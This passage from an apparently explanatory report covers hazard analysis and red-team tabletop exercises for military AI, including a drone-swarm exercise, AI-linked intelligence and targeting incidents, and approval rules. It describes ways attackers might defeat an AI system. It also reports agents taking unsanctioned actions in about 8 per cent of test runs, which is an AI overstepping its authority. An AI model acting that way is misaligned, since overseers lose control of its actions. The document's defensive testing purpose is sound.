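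STPA-Sec analysts start from losses because a list of losses is shorter than a list of threats and more stable, since threats change whenever attackers learn something. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, take this approach to protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They call it strategy, as opposed to tactics, which begin with the threat and the technical controls against it. Stakeholders can help set the starting point. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting* (2017) combines STPA-Sec with a "War Room" that brings in their view of the mission.

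*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for overlooking security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. A team can partly fix this by listing a leak as a loss, as the brigade did with L-3. But a control diagram shows commands and feedback, and secrets also leak through backup copies and shared screens, so the team should add arrows for everywhere the reports go.

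### Red teams that attack only the model

Most published AI red teaming targets something smaller than the brigade's whole system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), also largely from Carnegie Mellon, draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The cyber papers covered those stages better, but none reported an attack on an AI component.

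They criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting both the system around it and the harm an attack would do. Some researchers work hard to make a model reveal forbidden information without asking whether an attacker could find it with a web search. The brigade would make the same mistake if it spent a week coaxing the assistant into listing unpatrolled roads, when anyone living beside a road can see how often a patrol passes. Walsh and colleagues cite these two complaints as the reason for their own exercise.

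Sinha and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that its red teams need their own rules and institutions, and that cybersecurity habits would hold them back. They reply that attackers use whichever route is easiest, whether or not it involves AI. They also point out that a system can be insecure even when its parts are secure, and that designers can sometimes build a secure system from insecure parts. The latter matters for language models because many of their known weaknesses have no known fix, so the rest of the system has to provide the protection.

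The review is better evidence about what researchers publish than about what red teams do, because academics can often get access to a model but not to a military headquarters, and units that attack their own systems seldom publish the results. Tests of the model are still useful despite the criticism, since the brigade needs to know what the assistant will do when a filter fails.

### An exercise with a drone swarm

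Walsh and colleagues presented their exercise in March 2026. In its scenario, one operator supervises a drone swarm that watches a base's perimeter. The operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do, and the agent sends commands to the drones through a tool server. Flight software steers the drones, a computer vision model looks for people in the sensor data, and the operator receives status reports and alerts.

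The defending team knew this design and the attacking team did not. Both worked through the four steps of STPA, but with different aims:

| STPA step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | List those to prevent | Choose those to cause |
| Control diagram | Draw the actual design | Work out what any such system must do |
| Unsafe control actions | Find those that lead to the hazards | Do the same with incomplete knowledge |
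| Causes | Predict attacks and favour measures that work against several | Favour attacks that would work on several designs, and list what they still need to find out |

Both teams named the same four losses, but in different orders. The defenders put death or injury first, followed by damage to equipment or property, failure to defend the base and loss of sensitive information. The attackers put sensitive information first, followed by defence of the base, injury and equipment. If the defenders had divided their effort according to their own order, they would have put the least into protecting sensitive information, the attackers' first item.

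The hazard lists also largely agreed. The defenders had seven hazards and the attackers six, partly because the attackers combined missed intruders and false alarms into one hazard about inaccurate reporting. Walsh and colleagues think the similarity makes sense because hazards don't depend on how a system is built. But only the attackers listed a drone becoming uncontrollable, and Walsh and colleagues don't explain why the defenders left it out. Perhaps the defenders had just drawn an arrow from the operator to the drones and assumed that commands would arrive.

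The attackers reconstructed part of the defenders' design by asking what any perimeter drone would have to do, using a design process that the slides credit to Poh. They identified five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, staying stable on the route, and recognising things worth reporting. All five existed in the defenders' system. Keeping a design secret may therefore protect it less than its owners hope, at least when the task is as familiar as guarding a fence.

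The attackers then proposed 21 attacks, aimed at power, communications and the operator's attention as well as at the AI. Of these, 20 were relevant to the system, and the defenders had not anticipated 11. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed.

Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of the ten successful attacks were among the 11 that the defenders had not anticipated. The totals allow for anything from none to all ten, so they do not show whether the defenders needed to anticipate more attacks or to prepare better measures against the ones they had foreseen.

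### Fixed, to be tested and open

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the system gives no alert when an unidentified person is present.

One attack tried to make the system mistake intruders for friendly troops. It failed because the defenders already had a separate means of identifying their own side. Another attack aimed to stop the computer vision model from detecting a person. The defenders had considered two measures that might weaken it, but nobody at the table could tell whether they would work, and Walsh and colleagues concluded that only a practical test would settle it. The last attack exploited something the drones were meant to do, so it didn't require any part to malfunction. The defenders had no measure against it, and it succeeded.

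These outcomes suggest a way to sort a hazard list. A hazard is fixed if an existing measure stops it, to be tested if the argument turns on a fact that nobody at the table knows, and open if there is no measure. The invented brigade might sort three of its hazards like this:

| What could happen | Answer at the table | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a clerk's stolen login asks which roads have no patrols | R-4 limits patrol coverage to route planners | Fixed | Security officer checks the rule after each update |
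| A false police message calls the road quiet, and a patrol report contradicts it | The analyst sees both reports but may trust the wrong one | To be tested | Testers add the case to the user trials |
| Hundreds of reports, false or genuine, make the list too long to read | None | Open | Lead developer proposes a remedy |

The sorting saves testers from spending hours on arguments that a look at the design can settle, such as the argument that 400 reports take too long to read. It also stops a team from sending an open hazard to the testers as if a test would fix it.

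Before a hazard marked "fixed" comes off the to-do list, someone should confirm that the measure is in use in the brigade, because it may exist only in the design. If clerks borrow route planners' logins on busy nights, for example, R-4 stops very little. When an attack partly succeeds, the hazard usually needs splitting. If a measure works by day but not at night, the team can mark the daytime hazard as fixed and the night-time one as open.

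### How much the exercise shows

The exercise is good evidence that opponents can find things a defending team has missed, because the opponents found a hazard and 11 attacks. It is much weaker evidence about how well the method works, because Walsh and colleagues ran only one exercise, on a notional system, and judged success on paper. They do not report who played on each side, how long the teams took, who judged the attacks or what counted as a partial success.

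The paper concludes that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Its defenders anticipated 10 of 21 attacks, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether that is a good result. A team working from a list of known attacks might have anticipated six, or fifteen. The same problem affects the conclusion that system theory directs attackers towards the most valuable losses, because no team tried to attack the swarm without it.

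The 48 per cent should not be read as a forecast either, because the attackers chose which ideas to propose, and a real enemy would drop those that failed and repeat those that worked.

A stronger study would need several pairs of defending teams, matched for experience. In each pair, one team would use STPA-Sec and the other its usual method, for the same number of hours. The researchers would need to count teams rather than attacks, because attacks from one group are not independent. Six pairs is the smallest number that could give a convincing result, and only if all six favoured the same method, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good.

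The judges should not know which method a team used. Researchers could also build known flaws into the design and count how many each team missed. Finally, they would have to test a sample of the attacks, including some that the judges thought would fail. They could run some of these tests cheaply in a simulator. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of STPA that covers coordination to analyse such simulators at Norway's defence research establishment.

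### Running an exercise for the report assistant

A team can adapt the Pentagon's existing Cyber Table Top format. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (Department of War, 2026) describes three groups: an operational team that carries out a realistic mission, an opposing force that tries to disrupt it by cyber attack, and a leadership team. *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense) explains that analysts then sort the risks by their effect on the mission, which helps a programme decide where to spend engineering and testing time. The format concentrates on cyber attacks, so the brigade would have to add false reports, honest mistakes and misplaced trust in the assistant.

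**Roles.** The invented brigade needs about nine people for the exercise. An analyst, a developer, the data manager and the intelligence officer defend. Three people attack: someone who knows how language models fail, someone who knows the local militia, and an analyst from another unit. None of the attackers should have helped design the assistant. Two referees, a mission expert and a facilitator who has used STPA before, run and judge the exercise. The workshop in CISA's *Cyber Table Top Facilitator*, a US government training listing, similarly divides participants into red, blue and white teams, and also includes users.

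The players need some preparation. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching before a first STPA project. They cite a US Air Force team that completed both the teaching and the analysis in one to two weeks, then test-flew an aircraft under AI control. If the brigade can't spare that time, it should at least find an experienced facilitator.

The defenders get the full design, the hazard list and the guardrails. The attackers get only what a militia could plausibly learn, such as that the brigade uses an AI assistant, that the assistant reads police messages and that convoys tend to leave at dawn. They also get a written profile of the attacker they are playing, with its aims, resources and access. Sinha and colleagues recommend making this profile as specific as possible and keeping to it, because the attackers may otherwise turn to clever ideas that no local militia would try.

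A narrow briefing can also give false comfort. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares the problem to a bank sending in its red team with lockpicks. The team can test the doors, but if an employee spots the lockpicks, the team will struggle to test whether staff would let in a plausible stranger. Attackers who are told only about the assistant's search box will likewise attack the search box. Because the brigade's misuse stories include a corrupt soldier, the referees should give the attackers the control diagram halfway through and let them continue as insiders.

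Both sides should agree in writing that nobody will touch the live system, that nobody will be penalised for exposing a colleague's mistake, and that anyone who finds a flaw in a system already in service will report it to that system's owner the same day.

**Rounds.** Four hours is enough for a first exercise, or 36 person-hours for nine people:

1. Each team lists losses and hazards in a separate room, and the referees collect the lists (45 minutes).
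2. The attackers plan their attacks. The defenders write down the attacks they expect and the measure against each, and hand this in before they hear any of the attackers' ideas (75 minutes).
3. The attackers present their plans one at a time. The defenders may answer only with measures that exist or that someone has agreed to build, and the attackers may adapt each plan once (75 minutes).
4. Both teams go back over the attacks and ask whether the same thing could happen without an enemy (25 minutes).
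5. The referees give their rulings, and each fixed, untested or open hazard gets an owner (20 minutes).

Without the written predictions in round 2, the defenders could sincerely believe they had thought of everything. Round 4 makes the exercise useful for safety as well as security. For example, the flood of false tips leads the team back to the week of heavy fighting.

For each attack, the referees decide whether it would lead to a listed loss, whether the defenders had predicted it, and whether it would succeed, partly succeed or fail. They should write their criteria beforehand and rule separately. If they disagree, or if either can't tell, the attack needs a test.

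The two hazard lists from round 1 also give a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose the defenders list 12 hazards, the attackers list ten, and eight appear on both lists. The attackers found eight of the defenders' 12, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all the hazards, their list of ten implies a total of 15:

estimated total = defenders' hazards × attackers' hazards ÷ hazards on both lists = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

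The teams found 14 different hazards between them, which leaves an estimated one or so still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, which makes the true number of missing hazards higher. In the drone exercise, if similar hazards count as one, the defenders found five kinds and the attackers found six, including all five of the defenders'. The formula then gives a total of six, with none missing, which is hard to believe when both teams used STPA.

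A recorder, who can be one of the referees, writes down each attack, the unsafe control action behind it, the access it needs, the defenders' answer, and the ruling with the reason for it. *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions*, a guide to American tabletop exercises for emergency planners, includes helpful forms for this: a list of the player actions evaluators should expect, a participant feedback form, and a template that combines the exercise report with an improvement plan. The improvement plan should give each task an owner and a date, and the result should be kept in the hazard tracking system.

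The finished record is also a guide to attacking the brigade, so it should have the same protection as the patrol reports. Testers should receive only the cases they need to run.

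## What military AI incidents show about missed hazards

Real incidents show what people did with a system under pressure, whereas an opposing team can only attack the system as it imagines it. Most public accounts of military incidents rely on anonymous officials and unfinished inquiries. A hazard team can still use these accounts because it can list any plausible failure, while an investigator has to know what happened before blaming an officer or a supplier.

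The team reconstructs an incident by writing the user story that the people involved were probably following, drawing its steps, and separating what sources have reported from what is unknown. It then looks for the step that failed and checks whether its own hazard list includes the same hazard. The user stories for the incidents below are reconstructions.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

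In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident, for CNN, on 18 September. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN's four anonymous sources said American forces were preparing to intercept the ship until officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

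The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed any of this. It did not respond to CNN, and neither did Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the story to the Department of War, probably by mistake, since the other accounts trace it to CNN's sources.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest account of the events. A Special Operations Command analyst gave the chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to write the findings up as an intelligence report, which went out to the military. In Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started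 a war' between US and China*, the chatbot, not the analyst, combined the open and secret sources. That wording leaves open whether the chatbot searched government files by itself, in which case the analyst might not have known what it had missed.

The user story was probably something like "As a special operations analyst, I want to know what a ship is carrying so that commanders can decide whether to stop it." The steps would then look like this, with a star for each one that the AI performed:

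| Step | Who or what | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst | Asks a chatbot about the ship's manifest | Whether anyone had approved the tool for this task |
| 2 | Chatbot ★ | Identifies the cargo as nuclear components | What the cargo really was |
| 3 | Analyst | Accepts the answer | What the analyst checked |
| 4 | AI tool ★ | Writes the findings up as a standard report | Whether the text disclosed the use of AI |
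| 5 | Military staff | Circulate the report | Who reviewed it first |
| 6 | Commanders | Prepare to board the ship | Whether they had any other evidence |
| 7 | Officials | Look more closely and call off the operation | What prompted them to look |

The incident fits the scenario in which poor output goes unnoticed, whichever account is right. The error passed through steps 3, 5 and 6 before anyone caught it. MITRE's chain from query to harm has one person acting on the output, but here several people handled it, and the last one prevented the harm. A team that ended its diagram with the analyst would have missed both the danger and the check that worked.

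Step 4 may have made the error harder to catch, because a chatbot's claim looks like the work of an analyst who has checked it once it moves from a chat window into a standard report. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that officials who received the document had to work out whether the evidence supported its conclusion. It isn't public how they did so, or whether the analyst knew of the error before the report circulated.

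It is harder to decide whether the incident was also unauthorised use. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was being used" (The Western Journal). But a tool can be unsuitable for a task without being forbidden. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for giving all three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, at every classification level. On 1 May, the department announced agreements to put commercial companies' AI on its classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to a July letter about AI contracts (U.S. Senate, 2026). An analyst who used a chatbot to combine sources was doing roughly what the department was encouraging.

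CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a public product or a government one. If it was public, entering signals intelligence would have been a leak, even if the answer had been correct. If it was a government tool, the analyst may not have broken any rules. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so an analyst who followed the rules might have received the same wrong answer.

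The evidence therefore supports the view that poor output went unnoticed, but leaves open whether there was unauthorised use. These hazards call for different measures. Blocking public chatbots would keep secrets off outside servers, but it wouldn't help an analyst whose approved chatbot misreads a manifest. Only an independent check of the cargo would catch that error. Several officials told CNN that no single set of standards exists for verifying what these tools produce, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some of them also thought AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.

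Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their view that professional standards should ensure that no circulating intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. This aim is reasonable, but no number of tests could show that a system meets it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

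On 28 February 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. The Western Journal reported that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including about 123 children. In a letter of 13 July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 dead and asked the Pentagon for its complete, unredacted investigation.

Without that document, the public has only second-hand accounts of its findings. According to The Western Journal, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the military's internal review who said investigators had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting software. CNN had reported that initial findings pointed to outdated information in the preparation of the target list, and that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence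 was badly out of date. Both points appear in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

Other claims go further than these accounts. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on old geographical data, but Gulf News notes that the material they released does not independently establish this. In the same Western Journal article, Tyler Saltsman, who runs the military AI company EdgeRunner, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the AI "thought it was a military base" because its training data was old. He sells a competing kind of AI and gave no evidence that old training data caused the error. An old entry in a target list could produce the same error with any model, or without AI. Lynch compared the strike to the American bombing of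 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the 1990s, which resulted from bad map information and involved no AI.

The user story might have been "As a targeting officer, I want a current list of military sites so that commanders can choose which to strike." Keeping the list current takes at least three steps that the story leaves out. Somebody has to recheck each site, somebody has to correct the list when a site's use changes, and the software has to show how old each entry is. A failure at any step could put a school on the list, and the public accounts do not show which step failed.

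The accounts also point to different hazard scenarios. If staff trusted Maven too much, as the officials told Bloomberg, the case fits the scenario about reliance. If nobody realised that the entry was wrong, it fits the scenario in which poor output goes unnoticed. CNN's account fits neither very well, because someone did notice that the intelligence was old, and apparently the commanders could still have held back. None of the six scenarios covers a person in authority who receives a correct warning and goes ahead anyway. STPA covers this as a case where a controller receives accurate feedback but makes a flawed decision.

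The Minab accounts show a weakness in the invented brigade's requirement R-2. Under R-2, the assistant withholds its summary if the last load was more than six hours before departure. But a report loaded this morning can describe a building that nobody has visited for ten years. The assistant would link the claim to a report with a recent date and give no warning. The developers therefore need to store the date when someone last observed a place, as well as the report's date and loading time.

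### Drone boats that stopped during a test

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed during a US Navy test off California, and some stopped dead in the water. The Wall Street Journal reported the failures in November 2025, along with sailors' warnings about safety violations and possible loss of life. Anduril, the defence company whose software was involved, replied that such problems are typical of weapons development.

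Anduril is right that tests are supposed to expose failures before anyone depends on a system. This is the only incident here in which a test found the problem first. But the sailors' warnings show that a test can also be dangerous. A team should analyse the hazards of a test before running it, including where the support boats will be if a drone boat stops in front of them.

The user story might be "As a Navy operator, I want a group of uncrewed boats to follow my commands so that they can patrol without a crew at risk." The failure occurs between the command and the boat's response. It fits none of the six scenarios, which concern what a user asks a language model and does with the output. In STPA terms, a safe control action fails to take effect, as when the route change never reaches the last two trucks in the convoy.

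Engineers often choose stopping as the fail-safe for a boat that loses contact with its operator, because in open water a stationary boat does less damage. In a shipping lane, however, a stationary boat without lights is an obstacle. The team has to specify where and when stopping is safe, and what the system should do otherwise.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 4 to 14 per cent. The rate could be much higher or lower for a military task.

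Even so, it shows why a short demonstration proves little. If an agent oversteps in 8.2 per cent of runs, a team that watches a dozen runs has about a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it happen.

An ordinary user story describes what a person wants from the system, but not what the system may do to achieve it. That matters less for an assistant that only answers questions, because a person carries out any resulting action. But an agent might cancel a convoy because that is the quickest way to keep it off a dangerous road, and the user story's purpose of keeping soldiers safe would seem to support the cancellation.

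A story for an agent therefore needs limits of authority and a way to stop it. Suppose that the invented brigade wants its report assistant to act when a new threat report arrives. The team might write:

- Story: "As a convoy commander, I want the agent to draft a new route when a unit reports a threat so that I can redirect the drivers quickly."
- May do alone: read patrol reports and the route map, and draft a message.
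- Must ask first: send anything to the drivers, or request a drone flight.
- May never do: cancel a convoy, change anyone's access, or start another agent.
- Stop: the duty officer can halt the agent within ten seconds. The drivers keep their last approved route, and the officer calls them by radio.

Each line gives testers something to check. To test the limits, they should give the agent a task it cannot finish within its authority, such as handling a threat report that arrives while the commander is out of contact. The agent should leave the draft waiting and alert someone. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weak way to enforce the limits, because the agent may fail to follow it. If the agent's account has no permission to message the drivers' tablets, the limit holds however the agent interprets its task, provided it cannot use someone else's account.

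The stop needs its own trials. Halting an agent that is waiting for a question is easy, so testers should try the stop when the agent is halfway through a task, when several messages are queued, and when the network is failing, then check whether anything left the system after the ten seconds. The stop should cut the agent's access from outside, so that it works even if the agent doesn't respond. For a stop that protects lives, the brigade would probably want several hundred successful trials in a row.

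The last part of the stop, about what the drivers do next, comes from the same problem as the stationary boats. If the agent has already sent half the convoy a new route, halting the agent would leave two groups of trucks on different roads. The duty officer needs a list of the agent's actions and a way to reverse them.

### Hindsight and the incidents nobody reports

Knowing the result makes every step in the table about the Chinese ship look suspicious and the hazard look obvious. Any competent team would have listed it in general terms, since "the chatbot gives a wrong answer and the analyst believes it" appears on nearly every list of AI hazards. But such a general prediction does little good, because a team can't use it to decide what to build or test.

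A fairer exercise hides the outcome from the team. Someone outside the team collects several user stories and diagrams, some from incidents and some from systems that have caused no known trouble. The team lists and ranks the hazards in each case within a fixed time, and only then learns what happened. The uneventful systems are needed because a team that expects a disaster in every case will tend to find one.

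Evaluators should consider the length of the hazard list when they judge the result. A team might name 40 hazards for the ship case but have time to test only 12. If it ranked an unchecked identification of cargo 31st, it would have found the hazard but still missed the failure. Well-known incidents are also poor material for this exercise because most participants will recognise them.

Reported incidents are a biased sample too. The ship case became news because the error set off a dramatic operation and four people were willing to talk about it. If the chatbot had instead described real nuclear components as machine parts, nobody would have planned a boarding or looked more closely, and the mistake might never have come to light. People tend to discover false alarms when they act on them, but they often don't discover false reassurance, the error that kills soldiers in the convoy case.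 A team that drew its scenarios only from the news would give too much weight to false alarms relative to omissions.

The sample also can't provide a failure rate. TechRadar reports that, according to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million people entered tens of millions of prompts into its GenAI.mil platform in five months. Nobody outside the department knows how many of the answers were wrong or how many of the wrong ones mattered. The ship's false report may also have come from a different tool. One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but gave no number.

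The incidents also do not show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. In 2021, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work cited an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. He argued that AI might eventually reduce such errors. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without AI, including those that went well.

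Finding a hazard in time may also make no difference. If CNN's account of Minab is right, commanders were warned about that problem before the strike. According to Outlook India, a source familiar with US military policy told CNN that the forces have "no real guidance" on how a human reviewer should keep AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops. A hazard table entry such as "commander reviews the target" would not have provided that guidance.

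### Revising the brigade's scenarios

An incident should lead to a specific change in the user stories, diagrams, requirements or tests. A general reminder to be careful with AI would not have caught the cargo error. The invented brigade might make these changes:

| Incident | New scenario for the brigade | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Another headquarters receives the assistant's summary as a finished intelligence report | Mark AI-written text, link its sources and name the person who checked it | Plant a false claim in a summary and see whether the next reader traces it to its source |
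| Minab | A newly loaded report contains an old observation | Show the date when someone last observed each place | Load a ten-year-old observation in a report dated today |
| Minab | A commander receives a correct warning and goes ahead | Require the commander to record a reason, and send the warning to a second officer | Give the warning during a user trial with a convoy already late |
| Drone boats | The system stops and leaves people in danger | Specify a safe state for each stage of the journey | Stop the system with half the convoy past the last turning |
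| Agents | The assistant takes an action that nobody approved | Limit its account's permissions and add an outside stop | Set a task that the agent cannot finish within its authority |

The disputed facts matter less to the hazard analysis than to the inspectors general. The brigade can add the scenario about old observations whether Maven selected, ranked or only displayed the school, because the brigade's own assistant could mislead an analyst in the same way. Where two accounts of an incident suggest different hazards, as with the ship, the team can list both hazards and rate each for its own system.

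Whenever a false alarm leads to a change, the team should also write a scenario for the opposite error. After the ship incident, an analyst might start to dismiss the assistant's warnings, so the user trials need true warnings as well as false ones.

Dramatic incidents can take up too much of the test budget, so the team should rate new scenarios the same way as old ones. If a brigade's assistant never identifies cargo, a test about cargo can wait. The team should also record, next to each change, the date, the incident and how well established it was at the time, so that someone can correct the entry if investigators publish a different account.

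## Deciding on deployment and repeating the analysis

After the tests, someone with authority has to decide whether soldiers may depend on the system. That person probably missed the sessions, so the team should prepare a short file with the evidence attached. For the invented report assistant, the first page might look like this:

| Part of the file | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Uses covered | Route summaries and quick answers for this brigade's intelligence analysts |
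| Uses excluded | Choosing targets, sending orders to drivers, advising on roads outside the brigade's area |
| Top-ranked hazard | H-1: A convoy is on a road with a reported threat that the commander has not weighed |
| Guardrails and test results | The list of nearby reports included the planted threat in 300 of 300 tests. Analysts caught 42 of 60 errors in summaries. |
| Remaining risk | Analysts may miss between a fifth and just over two-fifths of the assistant's errors. Nobody has a remedy for a list too long to read. |
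| Conditions | This model version only, for 90 days |
| Risk accepted by | Post, name, signature and date |

Each excluded use needs a guardrail too, because an analyst in a hurry won't consult the file. The decision-maker also needs to know how well analysts do without the assistant. If analysts miss more threats when they search by hand than when they use it, refusing deployment also carries a risk.

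### Tying claims to evidence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to organise such a file. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues work at MITRE, CDAO (the Pentagon's AI office) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. An assurance claim is a statement that the people concerned must have enough confidence in before they rely on the system. An assurance case is the argument and evidence for that claim.

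The top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will do its job throughout its life without unacceptable risk. That is too broad to test, so the team divides it into smaller claims and agrees in advance what evidence each one needs. The brigade might write these:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lists every stored report of a threat near the route | 300 search tests without a miss | Analysts may skip the separate list of reports that have no map position |
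| Analysts notice when a summary leaves out a threat | 42 of 60 errors caught | Analysts missed the other 18 |
| Only route planners can see patrol coverage | Attempts to log in from other accounts, and a weekly log review | Planners may lend their logins |

The search tests support the first claim, at least for reports like those in the tests. But analysts in the user trials overlooked 30 per cent of the errors, which contradicts the claim that they notice missing threats. The team can improve the check, or rewrite the claim with the real figure and ask the decision-maker to accept it. Adding a second analyst who also catches 70 per cent of errors would raise the share caught to 91 per cent if the two analysts' mistakes were independent. They probably would not be, because both analysts would be reading the same fluent summary.

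Kapusta and colleagues want one case to cover safety, security, law and performance, because a system can pass separate reviews and still have a danger that none of them covers. In their example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously, and security testers check the software without trying such images. A single case should also save time, since offices can share test results instead of repeating tests.

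Kapusta and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which method of hazard analysis to use and who should do each job. They have yet to publish templates and examples. A team could therefore follow every step of the framework and still set its pass marks too low.

### A checklist for judging someone else's analysis

A reviewer who receives a finished analysis can ask:

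1. **Did future users take part?** Ask for an entry that exists only because a user spoke up.
2. **Does every step that the AI performs have at least one hazard?** Look for a hazard in which the AI gives no output, as well as ones in which it gives a bad output.
3. **Does every high-ranked hazard have a guardrail, an owner and a test?** A hazard without them needs a signature from someone who accepts the risk.
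4. **What did the team rule out, and why?** "Unlikely" is a weak reason. "The assistant has no connection to the drivers' tablets" is better, because it also shows which change would bring the hazard back.
5. **Did the team set its pass marks before testing?** Compare the dates.
6. **Did testers examine the version that the unit will receive?** Compare the version numbers of the model, the search software and the guardrails.
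7. **Did anyone outside the team try to defeat the system?** If so, look for what they found.
8. **Why use AI for this task at all?** The answer should mention an alternative, such as a map search.

The reviewer should trace the top hazards from user story to test result, then pick ten other entries at random and do the same. If one entry in five has a broken link, such as a guardrail that no one has tested, ten random entries have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. A sample with no broken links is only modest reassurance, because it can't reveal a hazard that was never listed.

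### Who approves what in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, approval involves several offices. Programmes still follow MIL-STD-882E for safety risks. Engineers combine a risk's severity and probability to assign it one of four levels, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules determine who may accept risks at each level. A representative of the users must formally agree before a high or serious risk is accepted. The Pentagon began reorganising its programme executive offices into larger portfolios in late 2025, so a team should check who now has the authority to accept risks.

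A different official authorises the system to operate on a military network after judging its security. A commander may still refuse to use a system that both officials have approved.

The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It makes hazard analysis mandatory for AI within its scope and, when the risk is major or higher, calls for teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. Ordinary office tools are out of scope if the material they produce carries little risk. A commercial chatbot could therefore be exempt when a clerk uses it for leave requests but in scope when an analyst uses it for convoy routes.

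Teams rate each use for ethical risk, including physical harm, and the rating determines who must approve that use. The approval levels below come from the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the official edition of the same policy.

| Country | Risk level | Who accepts or approves |
|---|---|---|
| United States (safety risk) | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| | Serious | Programme executive officer |
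| | Medium or low | Programme manager |
| United Kingdom (AI ethical risk) | Critical or severe | Second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| | Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| | Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate |

The British and American ratings measure different things. An unfair answer about a village counts as an ethical risk under the British rating, but under the American safety standard it would normally count only if it led to death, injury or damage.

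The British rating is also based on the assumption that the guardrails are in place and working as intended, which can change who approves deployment. Suppose the brigade would rate the assistant as severe without the analyst's check and moderate with it. If the team assumes that the check works, the Army can delegate the approval. But analysts missed 30 per cent of the errors, so the check does not work as intended, and approval may have to come from a higher level. The file should therefore give the rating both with and without each guardrail.

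Each major British defence organisation has appointed a responsible AI senior officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system moves from development to operational use, the Ministry of Defence requires the receiving organisation's officer to understand and accept the risk. The organisations' executive boards also send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

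Version 1.1 dates from November 2024. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the defence laboratory Dstl. Outsiders can therefore see who must approve each level of risk, but not the full guidance for deciding which level applies.

Practice is also hard to check from outside. Under the policy, any document made with AI must be labelled. But *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Without central records, the ministry would struggle to show how often staff label or check their documents.

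### The 30-day deadline and waivers

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War tells CDAO to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. Suppliers' ability to support this is to be a primary criterion in future model purchases. The department wants the latest models at all levels of the force, but the strategy does not clearly require every unit to switch every task to the new model within a month.

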